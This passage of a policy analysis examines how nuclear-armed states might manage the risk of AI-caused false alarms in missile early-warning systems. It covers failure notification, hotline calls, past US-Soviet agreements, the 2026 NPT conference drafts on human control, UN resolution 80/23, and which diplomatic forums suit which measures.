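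The answer might also be of little use. A government would deny an attack whether or not it had launched one, so a denial should hardly change the estimated likelihood of an attack. A useful reply would include facts the other side could check, such as the site and minute of a satellite launch and the rocket's heading, and a protocol could require them. The protocol would also help after an accidental launch, because the government responsible would have a strong reason to admit it.

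A state that calls to ask about an alarm takes a risk too, because it reveals that its forces may be on edge, and its rival might raise its own readiness in response. An attacker could also use the line to claim that a rocket had gone astray, hoping to gain a few minutes.

#### Comparing which functions stay human

Each side would list the steps from detection to the choice of a response and say which require a person. Kimball asked Trump and Xi to use their September summit to open high-level talks on nuclear risk reduction and on rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems. Messmer wants stability talks among all nuclear-armed states to cover how each sees the role of AI in its military systems. Two states could start with the same agenda.

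In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, who was senior director for arms control on the US National Security Council under Biden, says that to make the existing statements real, each government would need to understand how the other is integrating AI into its military, which both keep secret. A list of functions avoids part of this problem because it can leave out the software's design and performance, but it would still show a rival where to look for a person to deceive.

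#### A longer Biden–Xi statement

The 2024 US-China statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. An extended version could affirm human control "over that decision and over the assessment of whether a nuclear attack is under way", but nobody prominent seems to have proposed this wording. Messmer suggests bringing other nuclear-armed states into the pledge, which would not extend it to early warning or decision support.

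Each government would again include a matching sentence in its summary of a meeting. Vaddi counts the 2024 sentence as a win but would not call it an agreement, and he says the United States worked for a couple of years to get it. Chris McGuire, another former US official, recalls in the same conversation that when he first suggested a US pledge in 2021, Pentagon staff found the idea "weird" because they could not see why anyone would let AI decide.

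McGuire's views also show why the United States might resist a longer sentence. He thinks AI has to be used throughout NC3, expects it to help early warning greatly, and calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong. The wording would matter a great deal, because a sentence about who makes the assessment would allow all the software he wants, while a promise to keep AI out of the assessment would not.

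### What Washington and Moscow agreed before

#### The 1971 accident measures agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War in September 1971, with no end date. Article 3 requires each party to notify the other immediately if its missile warning system detects "unidentified objects", or if there are signs of interference with the system or its communications, whenever this could create a risk of nuclear war. Article 2 also requires immediate notification of an accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. Under Article 5, either party may ask the other for information, and Article 6 makes the hotline the main channel for urgent messages.

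These articles suit cases in which a warning system detects a real object but cannot identify it. In the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, the sensors had detected nothing and the errors arose inside the computers, so Washington could argue that it did not have to notify Moscow. Leonid Brezhnev complained to Jimmy Carter within days of the 1979 alarm, which newspapers had reported. In 1983 the Soviet system reported missiles that did not exist, and Moscow kept the episode secret until the 1990s.

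A learned classifier would widen this gap. If it labels sunlight on clouds as a missile with a score of 0.94, the object is misidentified rather than unidentified. Article 7 provides for consultations on how to carry out the agreement, so the two governments could close the gap without a new treaty by recording a shared understanding that Article 3 covers false reports produced by software.

#### The 1988 launch notification agreement

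Under this agreement, each party gives at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. The notices go through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, communications offices that opened in the two capitals the same year.

The 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other before launching intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missiles has outlasted most of their other arms control agreements. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, it said it would continue sending these notices. In November 2024 it warned Washington about 30 minutes before firing a new intermediate-range missile at Ukraine, although the agreement does not cover missiles of that range.

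The value of launch notices depends heavily on how many launches they cover. Suppose warning software detects 100 foreign launches a year and misclassifies one in 1,000 as an attack, or about one every ten years. Suppose also that officers catch 99 percent of these errors when they have a matching notice and none when they don't. They would then miss an error about once in 170 years if notices covered 95 percent of launches, and about once in 20 years if notices covered half.

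A launch notice also has to reach the radar crews. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket that Russian radar crews took for a possible submarine-launched missile, and the alarm reportedly reached Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Norway had told the Russian foreign ministry about the launch weeks earlier, but the message never got to the crews. The 1988 agreement did not apply because the rocket was Norwegian. Article 3 of the 1971 agreement covers unidentified objects regardless of who launches them, but only after a warning system has detected them, so it could not have prepared the crews.

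#### The year-2000 center

Many older computers stored years as two digits, and engineers feared that some would fail when 1999 became 2000. The United States and Russia worried that one country's warning screens might go blank or show false data. In September 1999 they agreed to set up a temporary Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability at an air force base in Colorado. Russian and American officers watched data from American warning systems together there from late December until mid-January, and the Russians could telephone their own command.

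No false alarm occurred. The closest thing to a real test came when US sensors detected short-range missiles that Russia was firing into Chechnya, which the center's staff could identify. Russia had broken off most military contacts during NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in the spring of 1999, but it returned to the talks on the project afterwards. The fixed deadline of the new year probably helped.

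#### The Joint Data Exchange Center

Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed a memorandum in June 2000 to make this kind of cooperation permanent. Officers from both countries would staff a center in Moscow around the clock and exchange data on launches that either side's warning system had detected. Each report would give the time and area of the launch, the general class of missile, its direction, and where and when the payload would land. The two countries would begin with launches of their own missiles and later add other countries' launches that might be misread.

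The center never opened. The two governments could not agree on who would pay taxes on the American equipment or who would be liable for accidents during construction, and disputes over missile defense then made the project harder to rescue. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev promised in 2009 to revive it but did not. A related memorandum of December 2000, which would have extended advance notice to space launches, was also never implemented.

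The center would have shared each system's conclusions but not its raw data or thresholds, and the same format would suit machine-learning software. If the American system had labeled an event a space launch and the Russian system a missile, officers in the same room would have seen the disagreement at once. As with two sensor channels, the comparison would be much less useful if both systems had learned from the same examples.

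### The United States and China as of December 2026

The White House announced the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in September and said the talks would be held by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI. The incident channel is a separate part of the same package. Beijing welcomed the talks as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

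It is unclear whether the exchange took place. It was still due on November 17, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. Trump then told reporters that they would create "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of the guardrails' content or timing. No public report seems to describe a separate session of the dialogue.

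The published agenda for the US-China AI dialogue does not include nuclear warning. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the preparations, expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". None of his reported remarks mentions nuclear weapons. In November, the two countries and Russia also promised a dialogue on nuclear risk. The full text, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), contains two sentences on nuclear matters and does not mention AI. Either dialogue could cover software that classifies launches, but neither has included it so far.

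A finance ministry can discuss commercial models, but the people who would know about a false alarm work in military warning centers. Unless the Pentagon and the Chinese military join the channel, it is unlikely to carry reports of such alarms.

#### What Trump and Xi said about human involvement

Bessent also said that the two leaders had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The wording quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) is that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". According to Xinhua, Xi told Trump only that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control".

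This understanding is broader than the Biden–Xi statement because it is not limited to nuclear weapons, but it is weaker in form. It appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and the two governments' accounts do not match. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

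It does little for early warning, because an attack assessment is arguably not a "military action". Still, a government that wanted the longer statement could present it as a written version of this understanding, which is easier than asking for something new.

#### What each would gain and give up

The United States would gain some insight into China's fast-growing warning network. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026) summarizes SIPRI's finding that China has advanced its launch-on-warning systems and begun holding some silo-based missiles at higher readiness. The faster China could respond to a warning, the more an error in its warning software would matter to Americans. In return, Washington would have to report its own failures to a country it accuses of seeking military advantage from AI.

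China would get the same notice of American failures and could reassure Washington without counting warheads. The drawbacks for China are larger. Any report China made would reveal something about a system it is still building, and regular reports might draw it into the arms talks it has avoided. In April its director-general for disarmament, Sun Xiaobo, said China had "no interest" in strategic stability talks, which he saw as a way for the United States to shift responsibility for disarmament to others. Beijing might also ask for a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first, which it has long wanted and Washington has refused.

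China and Russia signed an agreement in 2009 on notification of ballistic missile and space launches, and extended it in 2020 for ten years. China also gave the United States some advance notice of a missile test over the Pacific in September 2024. A regular notification arrangement between China and the United States would build on both.

The US and Chinese defense ministries have had a telephone link since 2008, but China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. A false-alarm protocol would need a line staffed by duty officers with standing permission to answer, because a minister who must first ask for political approval could not reply in time.

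McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that US-China relations allow at present. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The United States and Russia as of December 2026

New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026. Both countries had already stopped exchanging data and notifications under it in 2023, after Russia suspended its participation. Russia had proposed that both countries respect the treaty's numerical limits for another year, but Trump wants a "modernized" deal that includes China. After the NPT conference in May, Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said the conditions for a substantive strategic dialogue were "fundamentally lacking".

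AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that the three leaders have since met, and that Trump and Putin also met separately in Shenzhen, for the first time since their 2025 talks in Alaska. They announced no negotiations on a successor to New START. In an interview quoted in Hindustan Times' *Trump says deal on denuclearisation ‘hard to do psychologically’*, Trump said he loved the concept of nuclear reductions but found them very hard to negotiate. The Korea Times reports that China's foreign minister said the three countries would keep coordinating at working level. Officials could use those contacts to raise early-warning failures.

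The United States and Russia could adopt measures on warning without a new treaty. The 1971 and 1988 agreements do not depend on New START, and the hotline and the risk reduction centers already exist. The two countries therefore have much better agreements and channels for such measures than the United States and China have, although their political relations over arms control are worse.

The United States would learn of faults in Russia's warning system, which could be especially dangerous with Perimeter switched on. It would give up little by clarifying Article 3, since it has operated under the article for 55 years. Russia would gain information about American software at a time when STRATCOM describes AI as integral to its mission. In 2000, Russia also stood to gain warning data, because its satellites had gaps in coverage.

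If Russia is holding back strategic talks until the United States changes its wider policy, as Ryabkov's remark suggests, even a small technical deal would reduce its leverage. Russia would also resist any question about Perimeter. An exchange of lists of human functions would almost certainly have to mention that system, but a rule on notification of false reports would not have to.

Russia and China also have their own reason to notify each other of warning system failures. Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping China build a missile warning system. If the two networks share components or software, one fault could raise alarms in both countries at once. Their launch notification agreement would not cover such a fault.

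### The four measures on the four tests

| Measure | Clear wording? | Workable at home? | Can others check it? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notifying warning failures | Yes, with a fixed threshold | Yes, since reports follow the event | Rarely | Possible for Washington and Moscow, doubtful for Beijing |
| Calls during a suspected false alarm | Yes, if it lists what a message must contain | Hard within ten minutes | Partly | Most likely, as Xi has asked for something similar |
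| Comparing human functions | Only with shared definitions | Yes | No | Possible for Washington and Beijing, difficult for Moscow |
| A longer Biden–Xi statement | Yes, if it says who makes the assessment | Yes | No | Possible, but a shorter sentence took about two years |

A hidden failure is hard to detect from outside. The Soviet Union concealed the 1983 alarm for years, while the 1979 alarm became known through the press. A notification rule would therefore constrain a state with an active press and legislature more than one without them, and American negotiators could fairly object to that. As a partial answer, each side could begin by reporting one old false alarm that it has never disclosed. This would pose little security risk and show each side whether the other was willing to be candid.

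The call protocol does better because the two sides can rehearse it. Operators on the Washington–Moscow hotline exchange test messages every hour, so each side knows that the line works and is staffed. The two sides could also run drills with a simulated alarm and time the reply. Washington and Beijing have no comparable routine, and regular test messages would be a modest request to make in Miami.

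## The P5 process, the NPT conferences and other forums

A bilateral agreement does not cover false alarms in a third country. India and Pakistan have the least time to judge a warning, and neither would take part in talks between the United States, Russia and China. Larger forums can include more states, but many more governments have to accept their texts, and most of the diplomats who negotiate them have never worked with a warning system.

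### The P5 process

The P5 process is a series of meetings in which officials from the five NPT nuclear-weapon states discuss nuclear risks, doctrine and their disarmament obligations. It grew out of a British proposal and began with a conference in London in 2009. The five take turns as chair, act by consensus and publish little of what they discuss.

The P5 have produced a common framework for their national reports to NPT meetings and, in 2015, a shared glossary of nuclear terms, which China coordinated. In January 2022 their leaders jointly affirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine and began making nuclear threats, so a joint statement guarantees little. The sentence has lasted, though, and a late draft of the 2026 NPT conference document moved it from the preamble to the first operative paragraph (Elbahtimy, *One Day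 To Go*, 2026).

The P5 states have explained their nuclear doctrines to each other but have not agreed on a common one. China wants all five to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists this initiative among the working papers it submitted before the 2026 conference. The other four have not made that promise.

China took over the chair of the P5 process from Russia in 2024. If the five states have kept to their usual order, Britain followed in 2025 and France is next.

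It is unclear whether AI has ever been a formal agenda item. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a US State Department official, urged China and Russia to match the American, British and French pledge on human control, and said a statement by all five would be welcome. The five made no such statement, but Biden and Xi made their own later that year. Experts from the five countries have discussed AI in command systems at length in unofficial talks, but they cannot commit their governments.

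The P5 process continued in 2026. Liang and Flatoff (2026), in *Diplomats Prepare for Difficult Nonproliferation Treaty Conference*, report that the five states met in Casablanca shortly before the NPT conference, and that diplomats thought a joint statement there unlikely. The United States, Britain and France later issued one without Russia and China.

### The human-control sentence at the 2026 NPT conference

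The NPT review conference ran from April 27 to May 22, 2026. Its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, circulated a "zero draft" of the outcome document on May 6 and then four revisions. *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document* (2026), an unofficial and unverified comparison posted online, contains the fullest text of the early versions. Its key phrases match those in accounts by the United Nations and the Arms Control Association.

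| Draft | What it had on human control | What it had on technology |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, May 6 | Effective human control "over nuclear weapons at all times" | Agree on measures against risks such as interference in command and control |
| Revision 1, May 13 | "Human control and involvement over decisions to employ nuclear weapons" | The same, now naming AI |
| Revision 2 | The same, with "full and effective" | Agree on measures against risks, including those of AI |
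| Revision 3, May 21 | Nothing | Discuss the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies |
| Revision 4, May 22 | Nothing | The same |

The idea had broad support. Sethi and Samudra (2026), in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, list the Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea among those that endorsed some version of the language. Cambodia stressed that no state can delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system.

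In March the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference* (2026) listed measures to reduce nuclear risk, including data exchange agreements and crisis-proof communication lines. The twelve-member initiative did not ask for a commitment to human control, and on technology it mentioned only "potentially disruptive new technologies and cyber capacities". It drew largely on its older papers, so the omission probably reflects habit. Mexico, one of the twelve, was a leading supporter of human control.

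#### Whether any draft reached early warning

No draft appears to have mentioned early warning, attack assessment or decision support. According to Sethi and Samudra, the proposals concerned control over nuclear command, control and communications, which would include warning sensors. The zero draft applied human control only to "nuclear weapons". Its reference to command and control concerned interference, which suggests jamming or a cyberattack rather than a program's error in assessing a launch.

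The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026) reports that several states thought the zero draft did not sufficiently address AI in nuclear command systems, and several others wanted a clearer requirement for human control over decisions on nuclear use. Revision 1 addressed the request on human control by explicitly mentioning those decisions, which tied the sentence more closely to the final decision to use nuclear weapons. It addressed the concern about AI in command systems only by listing AI among the technologies whose risks states should discuss.

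A state that let an officer read out a program's "high confidence" label without looking at the data, as in the earlier example, would have complied with every version in the table. The word "involvement" does not rule this out, because in these drafts it applied to decisions and not to the information behind them.

A different paragraph would have done more for attack assessment. In the early drafts, the conference suggested that the nuclear-weapon states agree on measures such as notification and data exchange, the lowest feasible alert levels, and procedures that give leaders more time to decide. More time would let an officer wait for radar reports. Revision 3 reduced this to a call to "explore voluntary measures" and noted that no single measure suits everyone. Revision 4 still mentioned crisis communications and contacts between militaries.

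#### Russia's objection

Russia called the human-control reference unnecessary, according to Sethi and Samudra, and the president dropped it. They name no other state that objected.

Russia's objection is odd, because its own report to the same conference stated that human involvement plays a "decisive role" in the nuclear field, and the sentence in Revision 1 welcomed such statements. Russia's reasons are uncertain. It may have preferred a statement that it could reword at any time to a text that every other NPT member could quote against it. It has also long resisted Western terms for human control, and a sentence covering "all times" might have invited questions about Perimeter.

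Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to keep the question open as a bargaining chip. That may be true of Russia, but it fits the United States, Britain and France less well, since they had little left to withhold after publishing a broader pledge. Still, they do not seem to have pushed hard for the sentence. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records that the United States was ready to accept Revision 4, which did not contain it.

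#### The end of the conference

The conference failed mainly over a line that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons, according to Flatoff and Kimball (2026) in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. Diplomats told them that the United States insisted on the line and Iran refused it. Viet judged that there was no consensus and did not put the document forward. The human-control sentence had already been removed from the document, so the conference would not have adopted it even if it had succeeded.

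The failure also blocked a measure that could have helped. Under Revision 3, future review conferences would have held a session on each nuclear-weapon state's national report. The UN disarmament office would have collected questions in advance, and any NPT member could have asked, for example, who confirms an attack before the president hears of it.

On the last day, the United States, supported by Japan, tried to save the section on the review process by proposing it as a separate decision. Russia rejected the proposal, China objected to picking out part of a package, and the proposal failed. The next preparatory meeting is in 2028 and the next review conference in 2031.

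### General Assembly resolution 80/23

Mexico had more success in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. It introduced its resolution in autumn 2025 in the First Committee, which handles disarmament, and the full Assembly adopted it in December as resolution 80/23.

The resolution concerns the risks of putting AI into nuclear command, control and communications. It calls for human control and oversight, and urges the nuclear-weapon states to publish national policies that put this principle into practice. It covers earlier stages of a nuclear decision than any draft at the NPT conference because it addresses the whole command system, which, at least in American usage, includes the warning sensors and the people who assess an attack. The resolution isn't binding, and it leaves each state to explain how it keeps people in control.

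The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favor. The reasons in the table are inferred from what each state has said or done elsewhere, not from explanations it gave for this vote.

| State | Vote | Its own position on human control | Probable reason for the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Human in the loop for informing and executing decisions | Unwilling to publish policies on classified systems at others' request |
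| Britain and France | Against | Human control over actions critical to informing and executing decisions | Probably the same |
| Russia | Against | Human involvement is "decisive" | Sees no need for an international text |
| China | Abstained | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Accepts the principle but protects a warning network it is still building |
| India | Abstained | Humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons | Accepts the principle but wants one framework that treats all states alike |
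| Pakistan | Abstained | "Meaningful" human control over decisions on use | Reluctant to accept scrutiny that India has not accepted |
| Israel | Against | None published | Does not discuss its nuclear weapons |
| North Korea | Against | None published | Rejects outside demands about its arsenal |

The western votes are the most surprising, since the resolution's principle is close to what those three governments had promised in 2022. Sethi and Samudra name only Russia as objecting to the human-control language at the NPT conference five months later. That language covered only decisions on use and did not call on states to publish anything. The comparison suggests that nuclear-armed states resist a text more when it deals more directly with their warning systems and calls for more disclosure. The comparison is imperfect, though, because governments often vote against a resolution they cannot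 block and then stay quiet in a negotiation where another state will object.

Mexico does not seem to have secured a follow-up resolution in 2026, but the subject came up in the First Committee. News India Times (2026) reports that on October 19 the Indian member of parliament Manish Tewari said there that AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions" and that humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons. He did not call for human control at any earlier stage than India had before, but he acknowledged that the concern extends to the command system. India also sponsors a yearly resolution, first introduced in 1998, against keeping nuclear weapons on hair-trigger alert. A state that wanted India's support for a text on warning time could start from that resolution.

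### The ban treaty, REAIM, CEND and UNIDIR

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons entered into force in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Its first review conference is due to run in New York from November 30 to December 4, 2026.

AI was a theme of the campaigners' meeting on the eve of the conference. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that the Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto warned that fast AI could shorten the time leaders have to deliberate and to calm a crisis, though he accepted that it might identify threats more accurately. A ban-treaty conference cannot set rules for warning centers that none of its members runs, and many members would worry about seeming to legitimize nuclear use.

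Some nuclear-armed states have attended the REAIM summits on military AI, and four of them endorsed the 2024 Blueprint. According to SIPRI, governments have paid growing attention to military AI since 2023, at REAIM and elsewhere, after years of discussing it mainly as a question of autonomous weapons. The organizers postponed the third summit from September 2025 to February 2026.

Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament (CEND) is an American initiative that began in 2019. Officials from states with and without nuclear weapons discuss obstacles to disarmament, and nobody may attribute remarks to individual speakers. India, Pakistan and Israel have taken part. The group does not negotiate texts, and it is unclear how active it still is.

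The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) launched a centre and a forum in 2026 that could take up AI in warning systems. UNIDIR can invite experts from any country, including those outside the NPT, but it cannot bind governments.

### How the forums differ

| Forum | Nuclear-armed states | How it decides | Secrecy | Technical competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P5 process | The NPT five | Consensus | High | Officials could bring military experts but rarely seem to |
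| NPT conferences | The NPT five | Consensus in practice | Some closed sessions, but drafts circulate | Low on software |
| General Assembly | All nine | Majority vote | None | Low |
| Conference on Disarmament | All nine | Consensus | Low | Moderate, since it negotiated the nuclear test ban |
| Ban treaty | None | Consensus where possible, then a vote | Low | Scientific advisers, but no warning centers |
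| REAIM | Four endorsed its 2024 text | States endorse or stay out | Low | High on military AI, lower on nuclear systems |
| CEND | Varies, and has included three outside the NPT | No decisions | Medium | Mostly policy officials |
| UNIDIR | Experts from any of them | No decisions | Can hold closed meetings | High on AI policy |

NPT conferences and the P5 process leave out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which are outside the NPT. India and Pakistan have some of the shortest warning times of any nuclear-armed states. Of the standing forums covered here, only the General Assembly and the Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member negotiating body in Geneva, include all nine nuclear-armed states. Assembly resolutions on arms control are not binding, and the Conference has not concluded a treaty since the 1990s.

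Secrecy and expertise are harder to achieve in a forum with many members. A useful discussion of a false alarm requires strict confidentiality and officers who know the software. No forum in the table offers both today, although the P5 process comes closest because its members could decide to send such officers.

### Which proposal fits which forum

The P5 process is best suited to agreeing on shared definitions. It has already produced a glossary, and a second one could define "false alarm", "attack assessment" and "human involvement". Each state could then describe its own practice in common terms without changing any system. Officials could also draft a joint sentence on the assessment of an attack, to follow the 2022 statement. Agreement on that would be much harder, because Russia has just refused a weaker sentence.

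NPT meetings suit declarations about who does what. States already submit national reports, and the United States and Russia both used theirs in 2026 to describe human involvement. But no session lets others ask about these reports. States could try to revive the idea of holding one at the 2028 preparatory meeting.

The General Assembly can do little about how a warning center works, but it can use a resolution to ask every government the same question in public. When the UN asked states for their views on military AI, Russia and Pakistan submitted written positions. A follow-up to resolution 80/23 could ask all nine nuclear-armed states which steps before a decision require a person. More of them would probably vote for it if it requested voluntary answers instead of demanding published policies.

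REAIM is a better place for standards on testing and human judgment, because some attendees buy, build or use military AI. Its members could write guidance on training officers to doubt a program's output, which would be useful for air defense as well as nuclear warning. UNIDIR could run an exercise with invented data in which officers from rival countries handle a simulated false alarm. That would teach the participants about automation bias without revealing anything about a real system. CEND, if it is still meeting, could let Indian, Pakistani and Israeli officials respond to such ideas without being quoted.

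No multilateral forum suits the more sensitive measures. Reporting warning failures, calling during a suspected false alarm and sharing test results all require a small number of parties and trained staff who can act within minutes or hours. Two governments can arrange these measures between themselves.

### Whether consensus only dilutes the text

Critics can cite the 2026 drafts as evidence that consensus forums weaken whatever enters them. The human-control sentence stayed in the drafts for fifteen days. According to Sethi and Samudra, the reference to the humanitarian consequences of "any use" of nuclear weapons was changed to "the use" and then to "nuclear war". Elbahtimy (2026) reports in *The Clock Ticks Down* that Revision 2 dropped the call for no-first-use declarations. Flatoff and Kimball add that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific commitments on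 reducing the number and role of their weapons.

Part of the problem is the number of delegations that must agree. If each of 130 delegations independently had a 1 percent chance of rejecting a given sentence, the sentence would survive only 27 percent of the time (0.99¹³⁰). With five delegations, it would survive 95 percent of the time. That favors the P5 process, but a sentence about warning systems would constrain those five states in particular, so each is more likely to object. If each had a 20 percent chance of rejecting the sentence, it would survive 33 percent of the time, only slightly more often than in the large conference.

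Adopting a diluted text can also be worse than adopting none. If the conference had adopted Revision 1, it would have welcomed the nuclear-weapon states' existing statements on human control. A government whose promise covers only the final decision could then have cited the conference as proof that it had done enough, and would have had less reason to extend the promise to early warning.

But drafts are not always diluted. Between the zero draft and Revision 2, the president added AI by name and strengthened "effective" to "full and effective". Flatoff and Kimball report that most states also defeated an American attempt to remove support for the nuclear test-ban treaty. A large, organized group of supporters has defended that treaty for 30 years. Human control over warning systems has no such group yet, and many of the states that backed the sentence in May seem to have treated it as one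 item among dozens.

A text put to a vote does not have to be weakened until every state accepts it. Resolution 80/23 covered the whole nuclear command system and won a large majority, but no nuclear-armed state supported it. Advocates of broader commitments therefore have a choice between a weak text that nuclear-armed states accept and a stronger one that they ignore.

For early warning, consensus forums are probably better used to agree on procedures and definitions than on obligations. Negotiators can gradually weaken the wording of a promise, but it is clear whether a timetable for questions exists. Elbahtimy considered the session on national reports the most concrete element in Revision 3, and noted that the five nuclear-weapon states had been reluctant to accept it. Even in that session, they could have answered every question by repeating what their reports said.
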